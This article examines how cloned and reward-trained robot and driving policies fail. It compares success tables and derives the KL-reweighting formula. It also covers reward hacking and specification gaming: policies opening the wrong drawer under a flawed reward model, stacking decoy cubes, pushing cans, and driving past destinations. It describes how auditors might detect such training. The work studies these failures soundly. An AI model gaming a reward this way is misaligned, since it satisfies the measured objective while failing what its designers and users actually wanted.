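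Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect problematic policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that performed acceptably. They measured how often a detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, which would be 50% by guessing. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another reached 88.1% on the epidemic task and 57.1% on a different traffic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only identify policies that differ from the trusted one, and these include incompetent policies.

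Knowing the proxy isn't always enough to identify gaming, either. Krakovna and her co-authors see no objective way to separate gaming from ingenuity. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, an unexpected move that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Both were surprising ways to achieve a specified objective. The difference lies in what the designer wanted, so the tester has to know that too.

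Many reward-trained policies will show no gaming, because the reward is well specified or because the policy isn't capable enough to find the loophole, as with the smaller networks that still merged onto the motorway. A policy trained on a correct reward can also fail in a different way, as in CoinRun, where policies learned to run to the end of the level. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of reward-trained policies and 1% of cloned ones show recognisable gaming in some test. Gaming would then be strong evidence of reinforcement learning, but its absence would lower the probability of reinforcement learning only from 50% to about 48%.

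## What happens when both kinds of policy face the same test?

Most of the experiments so far tested only one kind of policy, but a few studies gave both kinds the same tests. Liu and colleagues did this in detail on the plate task introduced at the start. They fine-tuned one robot model twice, once by behaviour cloning and once by reinforcement learning, then changed how the scene looked, what the arm had to handle, or where the arm and the object were.

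### One model, two kinds of training

OpenVLA is an open-source vision-language-action model pretrained on a large collection of robot demonstrations. It did badly on the plate task at first, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the 140 demonstrations mentioned earlier. They then trained one copy further by cloning and another by reinforcement learning. In both copies, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones.

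The cloned copy learned from motion-planner demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tried sets of up to 64,000, but success levelled off at about 16,000, both in the training setting and on unseen objects and tables, so they used the 16,000-demonstration policy for the comparison. The other copy trained in the simulator with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. On unseen objects and tables, it overtook the best cloned policy after about 400,000 steps.

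Training used 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions of the object and plate. Each test then changed something else. Because the reward-tuned policy was already better in the training setting, it helps to compare how much of its own success each policy lost:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{p_{\text{training}}-p_{\text{test}}}{p_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate. For the cloned policy with a new starting pose, this gives (78.1 − 33.9)/78.1, or 57%. The success rates below are averages over three random seeds.

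| Change from training | Cloned | Reward-tuned | Drop, cloned | Drop, reward-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| *Appearance* | | | | |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong texture over object, plate and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| *Meaning* | | | | |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
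| New receptacle instead of the plate | 61.5% | 75.0% | 21% | 20% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Two new objects, one of them to be moved | 29.7% | 57.8% | 62% | 38% |
| *Physical execution* | | | | |
| Object and plate outside their usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% | 27% | 14% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the rollout | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

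### Physical changes separate the policies, new textures hardly do

The cloned policy lost far more of its success than the reward-tuned policy when the arm started in a new pose or the object moved. Strong textures over the object, plate and arm hurt both policies about equally.

Covariate shift can explain both results. Every training rollout began with the arm in the same pose, and the planner moved it efficiently to the object, so the demonstrations contain few of the arm positions in the pose test. The reward-tuned arm also started from that pose, but its mistakes during training took it to many other positions.

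The test with a moving object is similar. At the fifth step, the simulator moves the object elsewhere on the table while the arm is heading for the old spot. The planner never had to change course like this, but an arm that is still learning by trial and error often faces much the same problem, because it ends up in the wrong place relative to the object.

However, practice does not add visual variety to the training scenes. Both policies trained with the same 16 table surfaces and neither saw the added textures, so reward training gave no advantage in visual coverage. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that neither kind of training produced visual robustness beyond the variety they had built into the scenes.

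The results for new objects are harder to explain, because both policies trained on the same 16 objects, yet the cloned policy's performance dropped more. Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error taught the reward-tuned policy a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. Unfamiliar shapes probably also cause more slips and near misses, and only the reward-tuned policy had practised recovering from those. A new receptacle should cause fewer slips, and in that test the two policies' performance dropped by almost the same amount.

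The copycat problem is an unlikely explanation for any of this, because the model sees only the current image.

### Where the rollouts went wrong

Liu and colleagues also measured how often the arm grasped the right object and how often it kept hold of it.

| Test and policy | Grasped | Kept hold | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting, cloned | 92.2% | 90.6% | 78.1% |
| Training setting, reward-tuned | 97.4% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
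| New starting pose, cloned | 64.6% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| New starting pose, reward-tuned | 91.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Strong texture on object, plate and arm, cloned | 83.9% | 75.0% | 55.7% |
| Strong texture on object, plate and arm, reward-tuned | 80.2% | 70.3% | 63.0% |

In the training setting, most of the gap between the policies appeared after the grasp, on the way to the plate. With a new starting pose, the cloned policy was already well behind at the grasp, and the gap widened afterwards. Errors that build up over a rollout would produce this pattern, but the counts do not show whether a small deviation grew before each failure. With strong textures, the cloned policy was slightly better at grasping and holding but finished the task less often.

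In individual rollouts, the cloned arm kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it was already holding and never moved on to the next step. It also continued its movement after missing a grasp or after the object had moved, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such cases. When a strong texture covered the whole image, it repeatedly dropped the object just after picking it up, which Liu and colleagues attribute to trouble locating the plate. The reward-tuned arm completed the task in each of these situations.

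Liu and colleagues chose these rollouts as illustrations and don't report how often each failure occurred. Cloned policies failed more often after physical changes, but the success rates don't show what share of those failures involved, for example, grasping at an object already in the gripper.

Liu and colleagues addressed one more failure of the cloned policy before the comparison. The planner's recordings included moments when the arm barely moved, and policies cloned from them often got stuck. Deleting every action whose movement and rotation both fell below small thresholds removed about a third of the actions and greatly reduced the stalling. Cowling's motionless arm had a similar cause and fix.

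A policy that sees only the current image can easily get stuck in this way. If it outputs an action that hardly moves the arm, the next image is almost the same, so the policy is likely to output the same action again. After a pause, a demonstrator starts moving again because of a plan or a timer that the image doesn't show. The success rates in the tables come from policies trained on filtered recordings, so they understate how often a policy cloned from unfiltered recordings would stall.

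### How fair was the comparison?

The reward-tuned policy had also learned from demonstrations, both in pretraining and from the 140 extra demonstrations. Those 140 seem to have affected only the speed of learning, because a copy trained without them reached a similar reward after about twice as many steps. The experiment did not test a copy without pretraining, so it compares two ways of continuing to train a cloned policy. A policy trained on reward from the start might fail differently.

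The two policies also had different amounts of experience. The 64,000 demonstrations contain about 1.26 million steps, so 16,000 of them contain roughly 315,000. PPO trained for 2 million steps in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, a later repeat of the experiment. The amount of experience alone is unlikely to explain the performance gap, since quadrupling the demonstrations did not improve the clone further. A more likely reason is that the planner's demonstrations kept repeating the same kinds of path.

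Liu and colleagues point out that human demonstrations might be more varied than a planner's, so they might include the recoveries this clone lacked. The results also come from a single simulated task.

The 2026 repeat tested how much the result depends on the cloned policy chosen for comparison. Its clone, trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early, did better than the published one. On changes of appearance, it nearly closed the gap with the reward-tuned policy, succeeding in 74% of rollouts compared with 76%. On physical changes, it succeeded in only 46%, compared with 82%. The advantage of reward training in unfamiliar physical situations therefore held against a better clone, although the repeat used the same benchmark and model, with at most two training runs per method.

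### The same comparison on a real arm

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested cloned and reward-tuned policies on a physical robot. Several of them had also worked on the plate-task study. Their method, RL-Co, first clones a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. It then trains the policy on reward in simulation while continuing to clone the real demonstrations, by minimising

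$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward in simulation. The second, weighted by β, is the policy's error against the real demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$.

Shi and colleagues trained two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, in three ways and measured their success on four tabletop tasks with a real robot arm. For each task, a person recorded 20 to 50 demonstrations by steering the arm, and a program used these to generate 1,000 more in simulation.

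| Training | OpenVLA, average of four tasks | π0.5, average of four tasks | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% | 71.9% | 0% |
| Cloning, real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% | 68.8% | 10% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% | 81.3% | 65% |

Reward training in simulation also helped on a real arm. Each figure for a single task comes from one trained policy, so the study does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The 65% drawer result comes from only 20 attempts, 13 of which succeeded.

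Shi and colleagues repeated the starting-pose test on hardware, shifting the gripper by 5 cm and turning it by 30° before the pick-and-place task. The success rate fell substantially for the policy cloned from real demonstrations alone, less for the one with added simulated demonstrations, and least for RL-Co. The order was the same for new objects.

Appearance gave a different result, as in the plate task. Of two policies trained only in simulation, with no real demonstrations, one succeeded in 6.3% of real pick-and-place attempts. The other, trained with many different table and background textures, succeeded in 10.9%. Simulation training did little to prepare either policy for real camera images.

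The study lists the ways an attempt could fail, such as missing the drawer handle or losing contact while pulling, but does not include how often each policy failed in each way. It therefore provides evidence of the difference in success rates on real hardware, but little about how the policies failed.

### Driving gives a less consistent picture

Waymo's study *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Cloning worked well in the easier scenarios, which were common in the recordings. In the hardest ones, a policy trained on both demonstrations and simple rewards failed over 38% less often than one trained on demonstrations alone. Peng, Luo and colleagues later reported fewer collisions after using reinforcement learning to fine-tune models of simulated road users (*Improving Agent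 Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*).

These studies compared cloning with a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning, so they can't show how a policy trained only on reward would fail. Two other studies include such policies. Both trained them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and used Waymax, a simulator that recreates scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. *Physics-informed Imitative Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Driving* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024) counted any collision or departure from the road as a failure, while *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately.

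| Study and failure | Cloned | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Qin and colleagues, collided or left the road | 4.35% | 6.66% | 3.35% |
| Booher and colleagues, collided | 41.29% | 18.03% | 16.76% |
| Booher and colleagues, left the road | 14.22% | 24.73% | 21.65% |

Reward training alone made driving worse in the first study. In the second study, it more than halved collisions but sent more cars off the road. The planners in the copycat benchmark described earlier also left the road more often when trained on reward.

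The cloned policies differ from each other more than they differ from the reward-trained ones. Booher and colleagues used MTR, the imitation planner from the copycat benchmark, and gave it control only twice a second. They explain that small errors in the car's heading rotated its goal points and could move them off the road. Over time, the car drifted an average of about 30 m from the recorded path. This is a compounding error, but its size depended on how the model represented its goals.

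The form of the action can change how often a clone fails. Zhou, Qin and colleagues reported results for three drivers cloned from the same kind of data. The first, whose actions were changes of position, left the road in 4.1% of runs. The second, which controlled a simple model of a car's steering and acceleration, left it in 13.6%, although the rate varied widely between training runs. The third chose from a fixed list of position changes, and two thirds of its movements would have been impossible for a real car. The reward-trained drivers never made impossible movements, but they all used the car model, which prevents such movements.

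The reward-trained drivers also differed in how far they drove. In the results of Zhou, Qin and colleagues, the SAC driver covered 78% of its route on average, while two versions of a DQN driver covered 178% and 215%, driving far past their destinations. Waymax has a simple reward function that only penalises collisions and leaving the road. If the DQN drivers were trained on that reward, it gave them no incentive to stop at the destination, and the overshoot may have been specification gaming rather than poor control.

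### Did the reward or the situations make the difference?

An experiment has to change either the reward or the situations and keep the other fixed to separate their effects. The studies above include several partial attempts at this.

Liu and colleagues also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of recorded rollouts in which one earned more reward than the other. DPO uses reward but doesn't let the policy practise during training, and it did worse than PPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the sparse reward made rollouts hard to rank and that the recorded situations differed from those the policy reached by itself. The second cause would favour coverage as the explanation. But GRPO, which does let the policy practise and scores each rollout against others in its group, also did worse than PPO, so letting a policy learn from its own rollouts isn't enough if the algorithm suits the task badly.

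Shi and colleagues also tried the opposite, which was to keep cloning but take the simulated data from a reward-trained policy. For the drawer task, they recorded 160,000 simulated steps from such a policy, roughly as much simulated experience as RL-Co used, and cloned them together with the same 20 real demonstrations. Success on the real drawer rose from 10% to 20%, far below RL-Co's 65%. On pick and place, cloning 2,000 rollouts from a reward-trained expert worked much better, reaching 75.0%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary mixed cloning and 81.3% for RL-Co.

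The drawer experiment shows that copying a good policy is a poor substitute for practice in this task, but it does not show whether practice helps because of the reward or because of the mistakes it covers. The comparison matched the number of steps but not the situations. A policy that has already learned to open the drawer makes few mistakes, so its rollouts contain few of the awkward positions that a new clone will get into, whereas RL-Co learned from its own mistakes as it made them.

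The repeat of the plate-task experiment used the same reward but a different starting point. PPO ran for a million steps, starting from either the version with 140 demonstrations or the fully cloned policy.

| After a million steps of PPO | Training setting | Physical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Started with 140 demonstrations | 75% | 67% |
| Started from the cloned policy | 87% | 51% |

The policy that started as a clone did better than the other policy in the training setting but worse after physical changes, where it barely improved on the clone's 46%. Both policies had the same training signal, so the signal alone can't explain the difference. The study suggests that the added weights become harder to change once they fit the demonstrations closely. Coverage might also matter, since a policy that already succeeds most of the time makes fewer mistakes to learn from, but the study did not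 record which situations each policy reached.

All this evidence is compatible with coverage being the main cause, and the DAgger kart described earlier stopped falling without any reward. But in some tasks, no amount of coverage would make a clone succeed. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the demonstrator can see things that the policy cannot. In one experiment, an expert in a maze always knows where the goal is, while the learner sees only the squares around itself. The learner needs to search for the goal, but the expert walks straight to it, so the demonstrations contain no searching and the clone never learns to search. A policy trained on reward with the same narrow view did learn to search.

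Cloning worked well in the maze when the expert and learner had the same view, so the problem came from the difference in what they could see. Having the expert label every square would not help much, because each label would still point towards a goal that the learner can't see. Training with reward can teach the learner to do things the expert never did.

Grislain and colleagues argue that a similar gap hampers cloned drivers, because a human driver may hear a horn that the car's sensors miss. They tested this in Waymax by restricting what the car could see and comparing plain cloning with cloning plus a small penalty for collisions and leaving the road. With the full view, the penalty lowered the share of runs with a collision from 22.2% to 21.2%, and the share that left the road from 7.8% to 6.7%. When the car could see only 4 m around it, the penalty lowered the share that left the road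 from 7.2% to 4.3%, but the share with a collision was 24.3% with or without it.

If adding reward helped mainly because of the difference in view, the benefit should grow as the car sees less. The benefit for road departures grew in all five restricted conditions, though mostly by very little, while the benefit for collisions grew in two and shrank in three. The maze results are clear evidence that the training signal can matter by itself, but the driving results are only weak evidence that it does so on the road.

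A more direct experiment on the plate task would save every scene that the reward-tuned arm encounters during training, use the motion planner to compute the right action in each, and train a clone on those actions. That clone would learn from the same situations as the reward-tuned policy without receiving a reward. Coverage would explain the result of Liu and colleagues if the clone lost about 15% of its success with a new starting pose, and the reward would explain it if the clone still lost 57%.

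## What do failures look like when a cloned policy is then trained on reward?

Engineers who have both demonstrations and a reward usually clone a policy first and then fine-tune it on the reward, as Liu and colleagues did for the plate task. Cloning comes first because a robot rewarded only for finishing a task learns nothing if it never finishes. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded only completed tasks. Fine-tuning failed entirely when the cloned policy never succeeded, and achieved almost nothing when the policy succeeded in less than 5% of attempts.

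Many methods also keep the fine-tuned policy close to the clone because reward-based updates can erode behaviour learned in pretraining, as Gao and colleagues warn. Such a policy mostly repeats the clone's behaviours, but at different frequencies.

### How reward changes the proportions

One common way to keep the policy close is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the cloned policy produces a particular rollout τ, $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the fine-tuned policy produces it, and $r(\tau)$ the reward it earns. Training looks for the policy that maximises

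$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)\;-\;\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies give each rollout the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the clone.

To find the maximum, define a new distribution over rollouts,

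$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(\tau)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi^*(\tau)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts another KL divergence, which is zero only when π equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each rollout a probability proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

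Under this formula, a rollout that the clone could never produce keeps a probability of zero, however much reward it would earn. Other rollouts become more or less frequent according to their reward. Real training only approximates this, because a policy can't adjust the probability of each rollout separately. Chance partly determines what happens in a rollout, and a change to the network that makes one rollout more probable also affects others.

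### Success and a failure can rise together

Suppose a cloned robot should open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It does so in 17% of its rollouts, opens the upper drawer instead in 14%, and fails in some other way, such as missing the handles, in 69%. A reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. (The rewards are invented.)

| Outcome | Old share | Reward | exp(r/β) | Old share × exp(r/β) | New share |
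|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.842 | 37% |
| Opens the upper drawer | 14% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.568 | 25% |
| Fails in another way | 69% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.843 | 37% |

After training on reward, the robot succeeds more than twice as often, but it also opens the wrong drawer far more often, even though the reward model correctly ranks that outcome below success. Most of the cloned policy's rollouts were failures with very low scores, and these become less common as successes and wrong-drawer openings increase.

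While training has changed the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward exceeds the average for the rollouts it competes with. The overall average here is 0.30, so a reward of 0.7 is easily enough. Stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller β, gives different results. The next table continues the example and adds a second version in which the reward model has a worse error, giving 0.7 to success and 0.8 to the wrong drawer.

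| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Success, rewards swapped | Wrong drawer, rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 31% | 39% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 14% | 86% |

With the correct ranking, the wrong-drawer failure becomes more common at first, then declines once few other failures remain and success begins to replace it. With the swapped ranking, success rises and then collapses, which is the usual pattern in reward hacking. If training stopped early, success would have improved in both cases.

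### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

The example's starting shares come from *CriticHack* (2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a cloned diffusion policy on several rewards. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The clone succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

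Two of the rewards came from general-purpose reward models, which score a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. Robometer receives eight images from a rollout and outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last one. RoboReward-8B, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in *RoboReward* (2026), rates progress from 1 to 5. A third reward followed a recipe that Robometer's developers published, which rewards predicted progress at every step until the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. As a control, Luo and colleagues used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run used PPO for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts.

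| Reward used for fine-tuning | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

All five runs with the Robometer reward raised wrong-object failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The five runs with the task-completion reward changed them by −0.4 to 4.1 points, and three more runs with each reward showed the same contrast. The starting policy, the cabinet and the training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

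Luo and colleagues also followed individual scenes in a second drawer study, which began with a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. They paired 2,560 rollouts from before and after Robometer training. Of the rollouts that had first failed in some way other than a wrong-object failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. As in the worked example, successes and wrong-object failures both increased mainly by replacing other kinds of failure.

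The effect carried over to hardware. The experimenters built a real cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies from the first study on a real arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the clone to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after task-completion training. Success rose from 10.8% for the clone to 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after task-completion training, so an engineer who tracked only success would have considered the Robometer training worthwhile.

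### Why the reward model looked trustworthy

Engineers often check a reward model by testing whether it scores successes above failures. On the clone's rollouts, a randomly chosen success got a higher Robometer score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. This overall figure combines two very different ones. Robometer ranked successes above other failures 91.4% of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, so the weak result had little influence:

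$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914\approx 0.85$$

To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the upper drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the upper one. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not the upper drawer from the middle one.

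RoboReward-8B had the same fault, although its training data included videos paired with instructions that the robot in them had not carried out. Lee and colleagues also reported that more accurate reward models produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. This is consistent with the drawer experiment, where the learned rewards improved success. But average accuracy is a poor measure of a mistake that affects one uncommon type of failure, and this type becomes more common as the policy trains.

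### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues tested their explanation on a second task to see whether it could predict new results as well as fit known ones. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a second cube, the decoy. They had cloned the starting policy from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. This policy chose a cube mostly by position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked.

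This changes which outcomes compete. A policy that chooses by position can't easily learn to prefer the red cube, but it can learn to prefer a position. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, and training should favour whichever position earns the higher score. Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher. Before any training, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements:

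| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before Robometer training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | nearly the same red | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | nearly the same red | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | nearly the same red or blue | no increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions came true. In the first arrangement, wrong stacks earned an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. A reward for stacking the right cube removed the wrong stacks there, so the task did not force the error. In the second arrangement, the bias towards the second position helped the robot because the target was there. Success in the two harmless arrangements reached 88% and 84%.

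The third result is less obvious because the target is again in the first position. Robometer gave very low scores to stacks of the blue cube, wherever the cube had stood. The policy had the same position preference with both decoys, and across all its rollouts the target's position brought more reward. Adding an easily recognised decoy to the training scenes therefore also prevented the mistake with the similar decoy.

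The same flaw in a reward model can produce a robot that usually stacks the wrong cube or one that never does, depending on what the clone tends to do. Luo and colleagues suggest checking a reward before training by running the clone once, labelling its failures and comparing their average scores with those of the rollouts they compete with. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. It needs 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, but somebody has to know which failures to look for.

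### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also found a way to correct the reward without labelling any rollouts. After a simulated rollout, a program returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original place and re-renders the images, which Robometer then scores. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new images show both drawers shut, so there is no visible progress to reward.

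On the clone's rollouts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. Training on the corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as those from training on task completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the policies made no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real drawers, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials.

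Regenerating the images without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unmentioned object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the drawer policy worse. In 85 of the clone's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld reward from almost every success.

The correction requires a simulator that can restore the scene, and it only removes credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. A robot could still earn reward by, for example, placing the correct cube so that it looks stable from the camera's position but isn't.

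### What an earlier checkpoint reveals

If an auditor tests the Robometer-trained policy and sees it open the wrong drawer, that is almost no evidence about whether it was trained on reward, because the clone makes the same mistake. At the clone's wrong-object failure rate of 14.1%, the probability of seeing at least one such failure in 40 rollouts is 99.8%. At the fine-tuned policy's rate of 25%, the probability is practically 100%, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

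Even the rate is hard to interpret by itself. Another clone might open the wrong drawer in 25% of rollouts because its demonstrations were worse or the cabinet's layout was different. A saved copy of the policy from before the reward training, called a checkpoint, removes much of this uncertainty. The following figures come from adding the measured changes to the clone's rates:

| Outcome | Clone | After Robometer training | Growth | After task-completion training | Growth |
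|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 27.4% | ×1.59 | 31.1% | ×1.81 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 25.0% | ×1.77 | 15.7% | ×1.11 |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | ×0.69 | 53.2% | ×0.77 |

The growth factors contain information about the reward, because the reweighting formula also works backwards. If $p_0$ and $p$ are an outcome's probabilities before and after training, then for any two outcomes $a$ and $b$ that each have a single reward,

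$$r(a)-r(b)=\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]$$

In the invented example, success grew by a factor of 2.2 and the wrong drawer by 1.8. With β at 0.5, the formula gives the correct difference in reward, 0.1. An auditor usually doesn't know β, but it affects only the scale of the differences, not their order. In the real experiment, success and wrong-object failures grew by similar factors under Robometer, which suggests that their rewards were about equal. Their average Robometer scores were 0.64 and 0.61. Under the task-completion reward, success grew much more than wrong-object failures did.

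A tester would need about 200 rollouts from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 25%, by the usual approximation for comparing two proportions. In an earlier trial on the real robot, Luo and colleagues ran each policy only 40 times, so the rise in wrong-object failures from 22.5% to 37.5% could have been chance.

A change between checkpoints shows which outcomes the later training favoured, but not whether that training used reward. Further cloning on new demonstrations of the upper drawer would also have increased wrong-object failures. An auditor who suspects a particular reward model can test this more directly by scoring the earlier checkpoint's rollouts with it, predicting from the scores which failures should have grown, and comparing the prediction with the later checkpoint. Each additional type of failure whose growth the auditor correctly predicts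 makes a coincidence less likely.

### A strategy that was not in the demonstrations

In the drawer and stacking experiments, the clone already made the mistakes that later became common. Li, Zuo and colleagues report a case in which reward training produced something that no demonstrator had done. A robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After fine-tuning, the arm pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in a similar task that involved placing one object beside another.

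The reward was 1 if the object ended up in the right place and 0 otherwise, so pushing it there received the same reward as placing it carefully. Success at moving the can rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. Pushing is a good solution if only the can's final position matters, but with an open, full can it is specification gaming.

Li, Zuo and colleagues made three changes that made it easier for the policy to depart from the demonstrations. They removed the KL penalty, partly because it might prevent new behaviour. They also raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.6 during training, which made the policy's choices more random. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%, this raises the 1% to about 5%. Finally, they let each update increase the probability of rare actions by more than PPO normally allows.

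A clone can still produce a strategy that is missing from its demonstrations. A cloned arm that misjudges its distance from a can will sometimes push it, and occasionally the can will stop next to the pot. Li, Zuo and colleagues do not report how often the clone pushed the can before fine-tuning, so their result does not show whether reward training created the pushing strategy or reinforced pushes that the clone already made by accident.

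Reweighting can make a rare strategy dominant if it works more reliably than the usual one. Suppose the clone tries to grasp in 99% of rollouts and succeeds in 28% of them, while it pushes in the other 1% and succeeds in 90% of them. The policy controls which strategy it tries but not whether the attempt succeeds, so the formula applies to each strategy's average reward. Pushing rises only to about 3% of rollouts with β at 0.5, but to 83% with β at 0.1. All of these numbers except the 28% are invented for illustration. With a weak penalty, or none, something the clone did occasionally by accident can become the robot's normal behaviour.

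If an auditor has the demonstrations, regular pushing is much better evidence of reward training than a wrong-object failure. A policy that only copies demonstrations of grasping might push a can by mistake, but it is unlikely to do so in most rollouts with its gripper positioned for pushing from the start. Without the demonstrations, the auditor can't rule out that a demonstrator pushed the can and the policy copied it.

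### When does fine-tuning find something new?

Luo and colleagues tested pure reweighting by leaving the cloned diffusion policy unchanged and training only a small program that chose which of 24 fixed sets of random numbers the policy started from. Fine-tuning could therefore change how often the robot used each of 24 existing behaviours, but could not add new ones. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. In two of the drawer runs, the program concentrated on the behaviours with the highest Robometer scores, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. Successes in 64 rollouts fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, as in the example with swapped rewards.

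The formula was less exact when training could change the policy. Luo and colleagues reweighted the clone's 512 drawer rollouts by their Robometer scores, choosing β to match the increase in reward from training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description of this kind of training, because fine-tuning also creates behaviour that the clone's rollouts did not contain.

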